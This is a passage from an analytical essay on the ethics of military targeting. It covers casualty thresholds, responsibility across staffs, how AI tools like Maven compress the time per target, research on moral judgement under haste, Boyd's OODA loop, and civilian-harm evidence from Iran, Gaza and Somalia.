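The Pentagon dropped NCVs from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them effective or useful. Officials and outside advocates discussed a replacement while Lloyd Austin was Defense Secretary, but there appears to be no public record that the Pentagon reinstated NCVs. Similar limits may still exist, because the rules of engagement that set out when a strike must be referred to a higher authority are largely secret.

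More recent changes seem likely to reduce referrals. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration lowered the level at which officers can authorise lethal force and broadened target categories. Her sources are more than a dozen current and former national security personnel.

### When the case differs from the rule

Deciding in advance works only if the crew faces the kind of case the planners had in mind. A cut-off of five counts three children the same as three adult drivers delivering ammunition, though an approver might judge the two cases very differently. Software settings have the same weakness. Filler describes an algorithm trained in cities that reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian activity, so people relying on the algorithm may mistake civilians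 for hostile actors even though it is working as designed.

Circumstances also change between the decision and the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called casualty estimates "perishable" in 2015, and their method for making them left out passing cars, people walking down the street and bombs that malfunction. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of a building in West Mosul, Iraq, for two days when an American aircraft bombed two snipers there on 17 March 2017. More than 100 civilians died, and the Pentagon said the bomb had set off explosives planted by the Islamic State.

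According to documents that Defense Daily cites, the approver did not know about the people inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the approver would have refused the strike if he had known. A casualty threshold could not have helped him, because the casualty estimate would have left those people out.

Commanders can also treat a limit on civilian harm as permission to cause harm up to that limit. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that civilians fare better when the limit is low, since a higher one gives commanders more latitude. This is plausible, because people's later judgements tend to drift towards the first number they see, as happens when they estimate the price of German cars. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch still wanted some limit because, she argued, nothing otherwise forces planners to discuss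 acceptable harm before they enter a new theatre of war.

Gersten's experience suggests that a referral can be a formality. When he expected to exceed the limit during the campaign against the Islamic State, he sometimes woke Austin, who then led Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100", telling him to do what he thought best. An officer who has to wake a general will probably drop weaker requests beforehand, so the limit may still have prevented some strikes. But Gersten's account gives little sign that anyone at the higher level reconsidered the strikes he did ask about.

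David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero expected civilian casualties was far stricter than the law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. If he is right, a low limit also leads to deaths that no casualty estimate will include.

Defenders of advance decisions can answer that a good rule sends unusual cases back to a person, as the NCV did whenever estimated civilian deaths exceeded the cut-off. But a fixed trigger catches only the kinds of unusual case that its drafters foresaw. Under a cut-off of five, a strike expected to kill one civilian would pass even if that civilian were the only doctor in the valley. A broader rule could let anyone who notices something odd hold the strike and ask, and could make permissions expire unless somebody renews them. Permissions can be renewed ahead of time, but holding a strike to ask takes time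 that may not be available. Defenders can fairly add that people who judge each case afresh also make mistakes, especially when they are tired.

Advance decisions are safer when they forbid strikes than when they permit them. If planners put a clinic on a no-strike list, the pilot can obey without knowing anything more, and a mistake mainly means a missed opportunity. That loss can be serious, as Gersten thought Omar's escape was. By contrast, permission to bomb any rocket store with fewer than five expected deaths depends on facts that somebody has to check shortly before the strike.

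### Whether a staff can deliberate

The person who makes that last check depends on many others. For the casualty estimate alone, the Joint Chiefs of Staff relied on population density tables from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, on a technical group that calculates how far each weapon's effects reach, and on Defense Intelligence Agency records of religious, educational and medical sites. Ethical deliberation requires facts, alternatives, time and the power to refuse, and none of these contributors has all four.

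A targeting staff might deliberate as a group, even if no member works out the whole case alone. People speak of a jury deliberating, and the description is apt if the jurors hear one another's reasons and the verdict can change as a result. A staff could meet the same test. For example, an analyst tells the planner about a family living across the lane from a store of rockets, the planner proposes a later hour, and the lawyer asks whether the rockets are still there. The approver hears all of this and can refuse the strike.

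A targeting staff can answer every individual question properly without asking whether to strike. Philosophers call a related puzzle the discursive dilemma. Suppose three officers agree that a strike is right only if the building is a military objective and the expected harm is acceptable. The first officer thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the building is a military objective but the harm is unacceptable. The third thinks the harm is acceptable but doubts that the building is a military objective. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the strike goes ahead, but a vote on the strike itself would fail by two to one.

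Military staffs assign different questions to different people. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff rewrote one of the basic questions for casualty analysts to reflect that identifying the target was not primarily the analysts' job. This division of labour makes sense, but an analyst who doubts the identification may then assume that raising the doubt is someone else's job.

It helps if someone on the staff is responsible for raising the risk to civilians. The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Allam reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep it, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Rose and Allam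 also report that the American military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the reaction may lead to the programme's partial restoration.

Those deaths alone do not show what the programme would have prevented, because the United States also went to war with Iran in that period. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm. Either way, closing it was a moral choice about targeting, made months before many of the strikes it could have affected.

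### Who answers for the result

When a strike kills the wrong people, each contributor may be able to show that they did their own part with ordinary care. If the identification, the recorded location and the casualty estimate were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be wrong in about one strike in seven. Political theorists call the resulting difficulty of assigning responsibility the problem of many hands.

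Filler draws on a US Navy rule. A captain loses her command if her ship has a negligent collision, even if she was asleep in her cabin, because her job included building a crew that could act responsibly without her. A commander likewise answers for what staff and software do under her authority. Filler warns of a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation and procedure let leaders feel that a strike was technically authorised and not really theirs. Subordinates then get the blame, while leaders take less responsibility. Better records, such as a log of who entered which coordinates, help to establish what happened but do not make anyone answer for the deaths.

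The naval rule ensures that somebody is held responsible, but losing a command is different from being guilty of a crime, and others besides the captain should also answer for the choices they controlled. An analyst is responsible for a careless label, and a senior officer who lowers the standard of evidence is responsible for the additional mistakes this predictably causes. The approver is judged by the standard of the reasonable commander.

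Whoever sets a casualty threshold is responsible for all the strikes that fall below it. Suppose the threshold is five expected civilian deaths, and a force carries out two hundred strikes that are each expected to kill four civilians. Eight hundred people may die without the force ever asking a higher headquarters for approval. No approver has had to decide whether eight hundred deaths are acceptable, so the person who sets the threshold has to consider the total.

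Some harm will still be no individual's fault. The armed force can answer for it as an institution by investigating what happened and compensating the survivors. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon had authorised $3 million a year for such payments but paid out nothing in the year before the report.

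## How much time a decision gets and how much it needs

Rules and thresholds written in advance can shorten the last decision before a strike. Someone still has to check each target, though, and the pace of the campaign limits how long that check can take. Armed forces announce how many targets they hit, and officials have told reporters how many their software can handle. Outsiders have to use such figures to estimate how long a person spends on each target.

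### Targets processed and targets struck

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 with models such as Anthropic's Claude, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on Katrina Manson. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a similar claim in Manson's book by an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the Pentagon. The official said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognises objects in images. Because both sources give a fivefold increase, the figure of 5,000 may come from this one official.

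Neither account explains what processing a target means. It could mean that the software detects a vehicle and marks it on a map, or that staff complete a folder ready for a commander's approval. Completing a folder takes far more work, so 5,000 targets a day would be much less remarkable if processing only meant marking them on a map.

The count of targets struck is more certain. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing US Central Command (CENTCOM) updates, gave a lower figure of 900 for the first day, followed by 300 on the second and 500 on the third. The rate rose again between days 7 and 10, once American aircraft could fly over much of Iran and drop cheaper short-range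 bombs. It then settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The official totals roughly match these rates. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, or about 460 a day. By 6 April CENTCOM had counted more than 13,000, which implies about 280 a day after the first 13 days.

Few air campaigns have come close to this. The monitoring group Airwars, in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), conservatively put the combined American and Israeli rate at 1,000 targets a day for the first four days. Israel averaged about 478 a day in the first weeks of its war in Gaza. It hit 1,600 in Lebanon on one day in September 2024, but was down to 280 later that week. The American-led coalition against the Islamic State needed six months to reach 3,000 targets. Airwars warns that armed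 forces also publish counts of strikes and munitions, and that one count cannot be converted into another, because a strike may release several bombs and a target may take several strikes.

The first day's total is a poor measure of how quickly anyone decided. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the campaign resulted from months and in some cases years of planning against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. CSIS also says the force began with a list CENTCOM had long kept. In an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson agreed that a thousand targets in a day need not be due to AI.

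The later rate is more informative because staff had to find and validate new targets as the old list ran down. CSIS thinks this work probably helped slow the campaign, although aircraft also needed maintenance and crews needed rest. A force whose software processes 5,000 targets a day can therefore still strike fewer than 500.

### Minutes per target

A simple formula gives the average time available:

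minutes per target = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ targets

Suppose a headquarters has 100 reviewers who each work an eight-hour shift of 480 minutes, for a total of 48,000 minutes a day. The table shows how many of those minutes each target receives in total, and how many each person can spend on it if four people (say an analyst, a weapons specialist, a lawyer and an approver) share the time equally. The last column assumes that a single approver, working the same shift, must consent to every target.

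| Targets a day | Reviewers' time per target | Share for each of four people | Time if one approver sees them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 160 minutes | 40 minutes | 96 seconds |
| 500 | 96 minutes | 24 minutes | 58 seconds |
| 1,000 | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 5,000 | 9.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

The table assumes 100 reviewers who do nothing else all day. With 20 reviewers, every figure in the second and third columns would fall to a fifth, so each of 1,000 targets would get 9.6 minutes.

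With 96 minutes for the brick workshop, reviewers could ask for recent drone footage, find out when the bakery next door is empty and call the analyst who decided that the crates held rockets. With 9.6 minutes, they could read the folder and look at a picture or two. The approver's column is more worrying, because even at 500 targets a day, one person has less than a minute for each, however many reviewers have worked on the folder. A commander can delegate approval to ten officers and give each case nearly ten minutes, but then no single person sees all of the day's strikes.

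Averages can also make the shortage of time look worse than it is. Out of 5,000 candidates, reviewers might reject 4,000 in two minutes each because the software has plainly mistaken a tractor for a launcher. That would use 8,000 minutes and leave 40 minutes for each of the remaining 1,000. Quick rejections, like entries on a no-strike list, are fairly safe. A headquarters that instead quickly approves most candidates because they "look right" has the same average but is much more likely to kill the wrong people.

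For targets on an old list, the table covers only the final check. If 100 people had worked forty-hour weeks for six months on 1,000 targets, they could have spent 104 hours on each. But that work helps only while the facts stay the same. According to an Israeli analyst in The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, strikes in Gaza often killed civilians because families had moved into buildings that Hamas had once used. The army did recheck its stored targets, but not often enough. On the assumptions above, the 100 reviewers could recheck 5,000 stored targets in five working days, spending 48 minutes on each. A force could do that every month if it were willing to spend the time.

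### One person in two weeks

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the Iran war, one person did equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

Six months is about 26 weeks, so the planners of 2003 would have spent 1,300 to 2,600 working weeks on 1,000 targets, or 52 to 104 hours per target at forty hours a week. One person working two forty-hour weeks on 2,000 targets has 2.4 minutes for each. Working twelve-hour days without a day off would raise that to about five minutes. Assuming forty-hour weeks in both cases, the labour per target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600.

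Sankar was describing his own company's product, and he gave no records or definition of the work. Other estimates of the saving are far smaller. The Economist reports that a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps cited a classified study in which staff using Palantir's system planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people at the same corps had matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. That would be a hundredfold saving, but the figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. Newcastle University (2026) describes it as reducing a team of 2,000 to 20, although the assessment compared the corps with a different team from an earlier war.

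Sankar's claim is also hard to reconcile with Caine's account of months and years of planning. Both could be true if the one person did only a single step, such as matching weapons to targets that other people had already studied. But then we could infer very little from the 2.4 minutes about how long the armed forces took to decide what to bomb. If the 2.4 minutes did include that decision, nobody could have considered much before making it.

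### What haste does to moral judgement

Psychologists have tested the effect of haste mostly with invented dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. In a well-known example, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a parent must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers do not find and kill everyone. Psychologists call the answer that saves the most lives utilitarian and a refusal to kill deontological, meaning that it respects a duty or prohibition even when the result is worse.

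Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave such dilemmas to 82 students, who for part of the session also had to watch a stream of digits and respond to each 5. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers by about three quarters of a second but did not slow deontological ones. The researchers took this as evidence that people need mental effort to overcome an immediate aversion to killing. The students gave about the same proportion of utilitarian answers with and without the extra task.

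*Time and Moral Judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) did find different verdicts in two small experiments. In the first, people had either eight seconds or up to three minutes to answer. In the second, the researchers asked them either to answer quickly or to think carefully. Hurried people gave more deontological answers, but only in the dilemmas where the two considerations conflicted most sharply.

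A much larger study, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), found that neither time pressure nor an extra mental task affected moral judgements. It recruited more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, each of whom answered four dilemmas. Some answered either under time pressure or after a delay, and others answered with or without the extra task.

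Bago and De Neys (2019) offer a possible explanation in *The Intuitive Greater Good*. In four studies, they made people answer a dilemma quickly while remembering a pattern, then let them think for as long as they liked and answer again. When someone's final answer was utilitarian, their first answer had also been utilitarian more than 70% of the time. Most of these people gave the utilitarian answer without having to reason their way past an aversion to killing. They seem to have had competing intuitions from the start, and extra time rarely reversed the stronger one.

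The number of lives a killing would save may also matter. *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* (Trémolière and Bonnefon, 2014) found that cognitive load and time pressure made people less utilitarian when a killing would save a few lives, but not when it would save hundreds. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments on several kinds of social behaviour, concluded that intuition tends to favour avoiding harm to oneself and others. Taken together, the results suggest that haste has a small and unreliable effect on verdicts, and that when it does have an effect, it usually makes people more reluctant to kill.

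That may not fully reassure an armed force, because people under mental load can become more inclined to do nothing. *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) varied whether acting would bring the better result and whether a moral rule forbade or required it, and found this effect whatever the consequences or the rule. In the laboratory, doing nothing usually means that the person with the choice kills nobody. In a headquarters where a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, doing nothing lets it go ahead. No experiment described here tests that situation, but it is a reason to ask what happens to a target when a tired reviewer does nothing.

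### What the dilemmas leave out

None of these experiments measures whether a judgement was good. Philosophers still disagree about whether to smother the baby, so a shift from one answer to another cannot be counted as an improvement or a decline. The participants were mostly students or other members of the public, the deaths were imaginary, and the sessions were short. The results therefore do not show whether trained staff would cope better because they have rehearsed the rules, or worse because they may be nine hours into a shift with a superior waiting.

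The time scale also differs. Suter and Hertwig's hurried participants had eight seconds, which is close to what a lone approver would get per target at 5,000 targets a day, but far less than the 96 minutes per target that 100 reviewers would have at 500 a day. The participants who weren't hurried had at most three minutes. If people can reach a settled view of a dilemma in that time, the weighing itself may not take hours.

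But the dilemmas supply all the facts. The reader knows that there is one baby, that the soldiers are outside and that everybody will die if the baby cries. A targeting reviewer has to find out whether anyone is in the building, and the experiments don't test this. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1988) found that people choosing between gambles under time pressure first worked faster, then began to look at only part of the information. A reviewer who did the same could fail to check the house across the lane.

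The approver of the West Mosul strike did not know about the people inside the building, and he needed facts much more than time to reflect. Another hour would have made a difference only if somebody had used it to look at the building. The time a decision needs therefore depends mainly on what nobody has checked yet. A decision to strike a rocket launcher in an empty field may need a few minutes, while a decision to strike a house may need days if nobody has counted the residents.

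### Whether speed excludes deliberation

Gathering facts and hearing colleagues' objections take time, so a faster cycle seems bound to leave less room for both. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that judgement then becomes a procedure that people complete without reflecting. Somebody formally authorises each strike, but has no chance to interpret the context or question an assumption. She adds that faster decisions also spread mistakes faster, since a wrong assumption can affect many strikes before anyone learns of the first bad result.

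*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes haste that circumstances impose from haste that commanders create, a difference that also affects which precautions are feasible. Its example of the first is a nuclear missile that will land within thirty minutes of launch. In a milder case from Ukraine, Manson told Democracy Now!, the United States pointed out what it believed was a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. The paper's example of haste that commanders create comes from Gaza. Israeli sources have told reporters that their targeting division went from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day, that the work felt like a factory, and that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Some reported checks of about 20 seconds. These accounts are anonymous, but judging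 staff by the number of targets they produce would discourage careful checking in any organisation.

A counterargument is that the older, slower process contained little deliberation. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first chief, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Planners also printed documents and waited for senior commanders to review them, which could take hours or days, according to Singh in *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*. Nobody deliberates over a document while it waits for review. DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, says AI turns hours or days of work into seconds, but much of the time saved may have been spent on waiting and copying.

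Slower staffs also missed information. Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Some of the unread material might show a launcher or children at a gate. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), CENTCOM's spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, makes the official argument that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification.

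Cukor's percentages can be used to estimate how much time software could free. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes, 97 for gathering and 3 for analysis, and software cuts the gathering to 9.7 minutes. Staff who handle the same number of targets can now analyse each one for about 90 minutes. If they handle twice as many, they still have 40 minutes for each. They can therefore work faster and more carefully until they handle nearly eight times as many targets, when they are back to 3 minutes each. Beyond that, they have less time to think than they had before the software.

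This calculation leaves out the time needed to check the software, a difficulty that Amoroso and colleagues raise about nuclear early warning. Their reasoning also applies to targeting. A system that is right 95% of the time does not show which 5% of its answers are wrong. It can make errors that no person would make, so a reviewer cannot rely on knowing where people usually go wrong. And if the software cannot show why it flagged a building, someone has to reconstruct the evidence. If all this takes 30 minutes a target, a staff that doubles its output has about 10 minutes left for analysis instead of 40. The check could take more time than the software saves, especially when a single mistake would be disastrous. Checking time also varies by task. A person can confirm in seconds that a box on a photograph contains a lorry, but may need a day to confirm that its driver is a fighter.

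### Where the saved time goes

A headquarters can use the time it saves to check targets, handle more of them, or reduce its staff. In the XVIII Airborne Corps result, the whole gain was a smaller staff, with 20 people matching the output of 2,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects software to let fewer people plan air operations faster while keeping the quality and the human judgement. That may be possible, but hours saved by cutting staff can't be used to recheck targets.

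The available evidence points mostly towards more targets. A European general told The Economist that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped for 3,000. If staffing stayed the same, the thirtyfold increase to 300 would leave just over 3 minutes for every 100 that people used to spend on a target, including the time spent gathering information. Some of the people who did the checking are also gone. An official told The Economist that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team was down to a third of its former staff, and that the cuts had fallen hardest on those who worked on planning and inside the cells that run strikes.

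Supporters can cite The Economist's judgement that modern systems cause fewer civilian casualties per strike than older methods did, and some officers say the software recognises civilian objects better than a harried analyst. But total mistakes can rise even as the error rate falls, if the number of strikes grows enough. If software halved the proportion of mistaken strikes but allowed five times as many strikes, there would be two and a half times as many mistakes. A commander might still defend the larger campaign on military grounds, but not by citing the lower rate alone.

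An Israeli source told The Economist that AI can help a good intelligence officer reduce collateral damage, but will just as readily help an officer who wants more targets and cares less about who gets hurt. The orders and rewards that a headquarters gives its staff largely determine how they use the software. Staff who must meet a daily quota will use spare minutes to find another target. They are more likely to recheck the targets they already have if a superior also asks how many candidates they rejected, and why.

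Outsiders cannot yet test Hawkins's statement that analysts in the Iran campaign now concentrate on verification. Manson told Hendrix that judging it would require the military to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many separate sources it uses to confirm each target. Some of the people she interviewed argue that Maven could make this easier, because it tags every piece of data and lets an investigator trace a decision. If they are right, the Pentagon already has much of what it needs to calculate the minutes spent per target, using the actual number of reviewers instead of the hypothetical 100.

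## The case for speed

Officers who want a shorter targeting cycle argue that a force which decides more slowly than its enemy loses targets, then soldiers, and eventually perhaps the war. They want to shorten the time spent on human judgement because it is the step that delays the cycle. They say this would kill no more innocent people than it saves, because software notices what a tired analyst overlooks and a short war kills fewer people than a long one. If all of this is true, an approver who asks for another hour puts people in danger to keep a clear conscience.

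Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports versions of this argument from a British conference. Rupert Jones, a retired major general, described war as a race in which the side that decides faster will probably gain momentum, even if its decisions are imperfect. Keith Dear, who runs a technology centre at Fujitsu, said that keeping someone in the loop as warfare speeds up would be "a choice to lose". *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, quotes the American general Chris Donahue making a similar point. Donahue, whose corps had passed targets to Ukraine, came home believing that America's adversaries would force the country to automate.

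The legal argument for speed rests on military necessity, the principle that a force may do what it must to defeat its enemy unless another rule forbids it. The duty to take feasible precautions is one such rule, so military necessity alone does not justify rushing.

### Boyd's loop

Much of the vocabulary of speed comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force in 1975 and spent years briefing the Pentagon on why armies win. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he described each side in a fight as going through a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot sees another aircraft turn, uses training and expectation to work out what the turn means, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. The manoeuvre changes the situation, and both pilots start the loop again.

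Boyd used "tempo" to mean the rhythm of one side's loops compared with the other's. He advised forces to keep a faster rhythm than the enemy or, better, to get "inside" the enemy's loop, so that the enemy keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. The idea grew out of aircraft design. Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy quickly and so switch manoeuvres before its opponent, which is different from having a higher top speed.

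In his slides, Boyd recommends stretching out the enemy's time as well as compressing one's own. A force can do that by jamming radars or laying false trails, without giving its own lawyers less time. Grant Hammond writes in his introduction to the slides that, for Boyd, rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

In *Speed versus Quickness*, Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, illustrates the difference with the Normandy landings. He writes that the Allies spent months persuading the Germans that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and read German codes to check whether the deception was working. German units reacted faster than Allied ones on the battlefield, but their high command held back the tanks because it expected the main attack elsewhere. HCSS (2025), a Dutch strategic studies centre, likewise interprets Boyd as saying that the real advantage comes from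 disrupting how an opponent understands events.

Officers who cite Boyd in support of a faster cycle have a basis in his slides, which call for quick decisions and a "quick kill". But orientation, a step in his cycle, includes much of the work of establishing who the men in a yard are and whether they are still there. A targeting staff that skips those questions to save time completes each loop faster but understands less. Spinney thought that American drone crews were already undermining their own understanding by letting their expectations shape what they saw.

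Success can make the problem worse. Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026) describes a unit whose first strikes go well. Its system then finds more of the same pattern and its analysts confirm it, while the understanding of the situation behind that pattern goes out of date. A staff that has found rockets in ten workshops with trucks outside will readily believe that an eleventh workshop with trucks outside also holds rockets.

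A theory of duels may also apply only partly to a headquarters. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, points out that a large force consists of many people who depend on one another and work through their loops at different paces. If one loop is fast, its errors may simply reach the others sooner.

### Sorting targets by urgency

Whether the slower side loses depends first on what it is aiming at. The times in this table are rough estimates.

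| Target | What sets the deadline | Time available | When people can deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | The missile's flight | Seconds to minutes | Before the battle, when they set up the defence |
| Gun firing on troops | The next shell | Each minute has a cost | Beforehand, with a brief look at the surroundings |
| Mobile launcher | The crew's plan to fire or drive away | Minutes to hours | Beforehand about launchers, on the spot about this one |
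| Building that has stood for years | Usually the attacker's own plan | Days to years | At any time before the strike |

A missile that flies at one kilometre a second arrives a minute after a radar detects it sixty kilometres away. An operator who spends thirty seconds consulting a superior has used half the available time. In this case a slow defender loses, and human judgement may well cause the delay. Nobody is aboard an incoming missile, so the main moral risk is mistaking an airliner or a friendly aircraft for one, as happened when Patriot batteries shot down allied planes in 2003. People can weigh that risk in advance by deciding when and where in the sky the battery may fire automatically.

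The case for speed is almost as strong when troops are under shellfire. Identification takes longest with most targets, but a gun can be identified by its fire. The commander still needs to know what is next to the gun, which an observer may be able to report in a minute. The commander may also have alternatives, such as using a smaller shell, laying a smokescreen or moving the troops.

A mobile launcher is the best example for advocates of speed, because it can kill many people and then disappear. The suspected launcher the Ukrainians hit within 18 minutes might have been gone in an hour. But a launcher seen from above can resemble an ordinary truck, so haste is riskier than it is with a gun that is already firing.

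It is also unclear that moral judgement takes up much of the time before such a strike. Baptist News Global reports that the American sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike took 45 minutes in the 2003 Iraq war, and that Maven's first test took more than 12 hours. Maven matched the older process four years and ten versions later, which suggests that much of the early delay came from the software and from learning to use it. If an approver spends five minutes of a 45-minute sequence thinking about the strike, cutting those five minutes saves a ninth of the time. Approvers may spend even less time than that, since one officer told Manson about agreeing with Maven's detections in a rapid series ("Accept. Accept. Accept.").

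The enemy rarely sets the deadline for striking a building that has stood for years. A strike may still be urgent if a headquarters is holding a meeting that ends at noon, or if a radar threatens aircraft due overhead that night. A planner can also argue that a campaign needs surprise, since missile crews scatter once the first bombs fall, but surprise determines only the hour of the strike, and the staff can examine the building in the weeks before.

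On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile struck an elementary school at Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images in which a wall separating the school from a naval compound appears between 2013 and 2016. The attackers therefore had about ten years to notice the wall before the strike.

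Striking quickly can endanger civilians when the target is a person inside a building. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explains in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* that forces often find it easier to locate a man at night, when he is at home with his children. Waiting until he leaves risks losing him but may spare everyone else in the house.

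It is harder to test whether the slower side loses the war, because no two wars differ only in how fast one side decides. Somalia does show that more strikes do not guarantee success. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts a record 132 American strikes there in 2025. Over roughly the same period, al-Shabaab, the local branch of al-Qaeda, took back much of the territory it had lost in 2022 and 2023. But 77 of the 132 strikes hit a rival group, the Islamic State, where local ground troops were advancing, and that campaign went better. The Somali government was also in a political crisis. Most likely, air strikes help when troops on the ground can take advantage of them, and striking faster is a poor substitute for having those troops.

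### Claims that the software spares civilians

The moral case for speed depends on the claim that faster targeting does not kill more innocent people than it saves. In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, Thorne (2020), an American air force officer, argues carefully for military AI, though less directly for speed. He starts from Walzer's principle that soldiers must minimise the harm they can foresee. Software can help them foresee more by identifying objects more reliably, combining more information about who is nearby and predicting a bomb's effects beyond its target. He concludes that a human analyst working with such software is, for now, the most ethical arrangement.

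Thorne retells two cases from Lucas Kunce, a Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team killed a civilian who seemed to be throwing a grenade but was holding a shoe. One of his Marines shot a young girl in a car the unit believed was a bomb. People who worked on Maven make similar claims. One wrote that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Another, who had witnessed a deadly friendly-fire attack by American forces, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot.

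Some of these claims may be right, but nobody can rerun the events to find out. They are also a better argument for clearer sight than for faster approval. Kunce's Marines had seconds to decide and could not see the shoe clearly. A system that recognised the shoe would have saved the man by giving them a reason to stop.

Dear goes further, arguing that once a machine outperforms people on the legal tests for a strike, it becomes unethical not to delegate to it. That conclusion depends on measuring performance in conditions like those of the war. Early results were poor. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's first detections were wrong. Air Force Times describes another American targeting system that was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. The general who disclosed this attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. Current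 models are better, but the episode shows that test results from one setting may be a poor guide to performance in another.

Better detection can also lead to more deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader at Barisha, in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander then called in an attack. The survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

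Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was about who was in it, and without the detection there might have been no attack. The case shows only that detecting more objects does not by itself make people safer. It does not show that the commander was careless, because there were troops about three hundred metres away and the commander could reasonably fear an unknown vehicle.

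### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether such software spares civilians overall. On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a joint analysis that tries to compare whole campaigns. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years on either side of December 2017, when, according to Manson's reporting, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row of the table is calculated from those counts.

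| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike.

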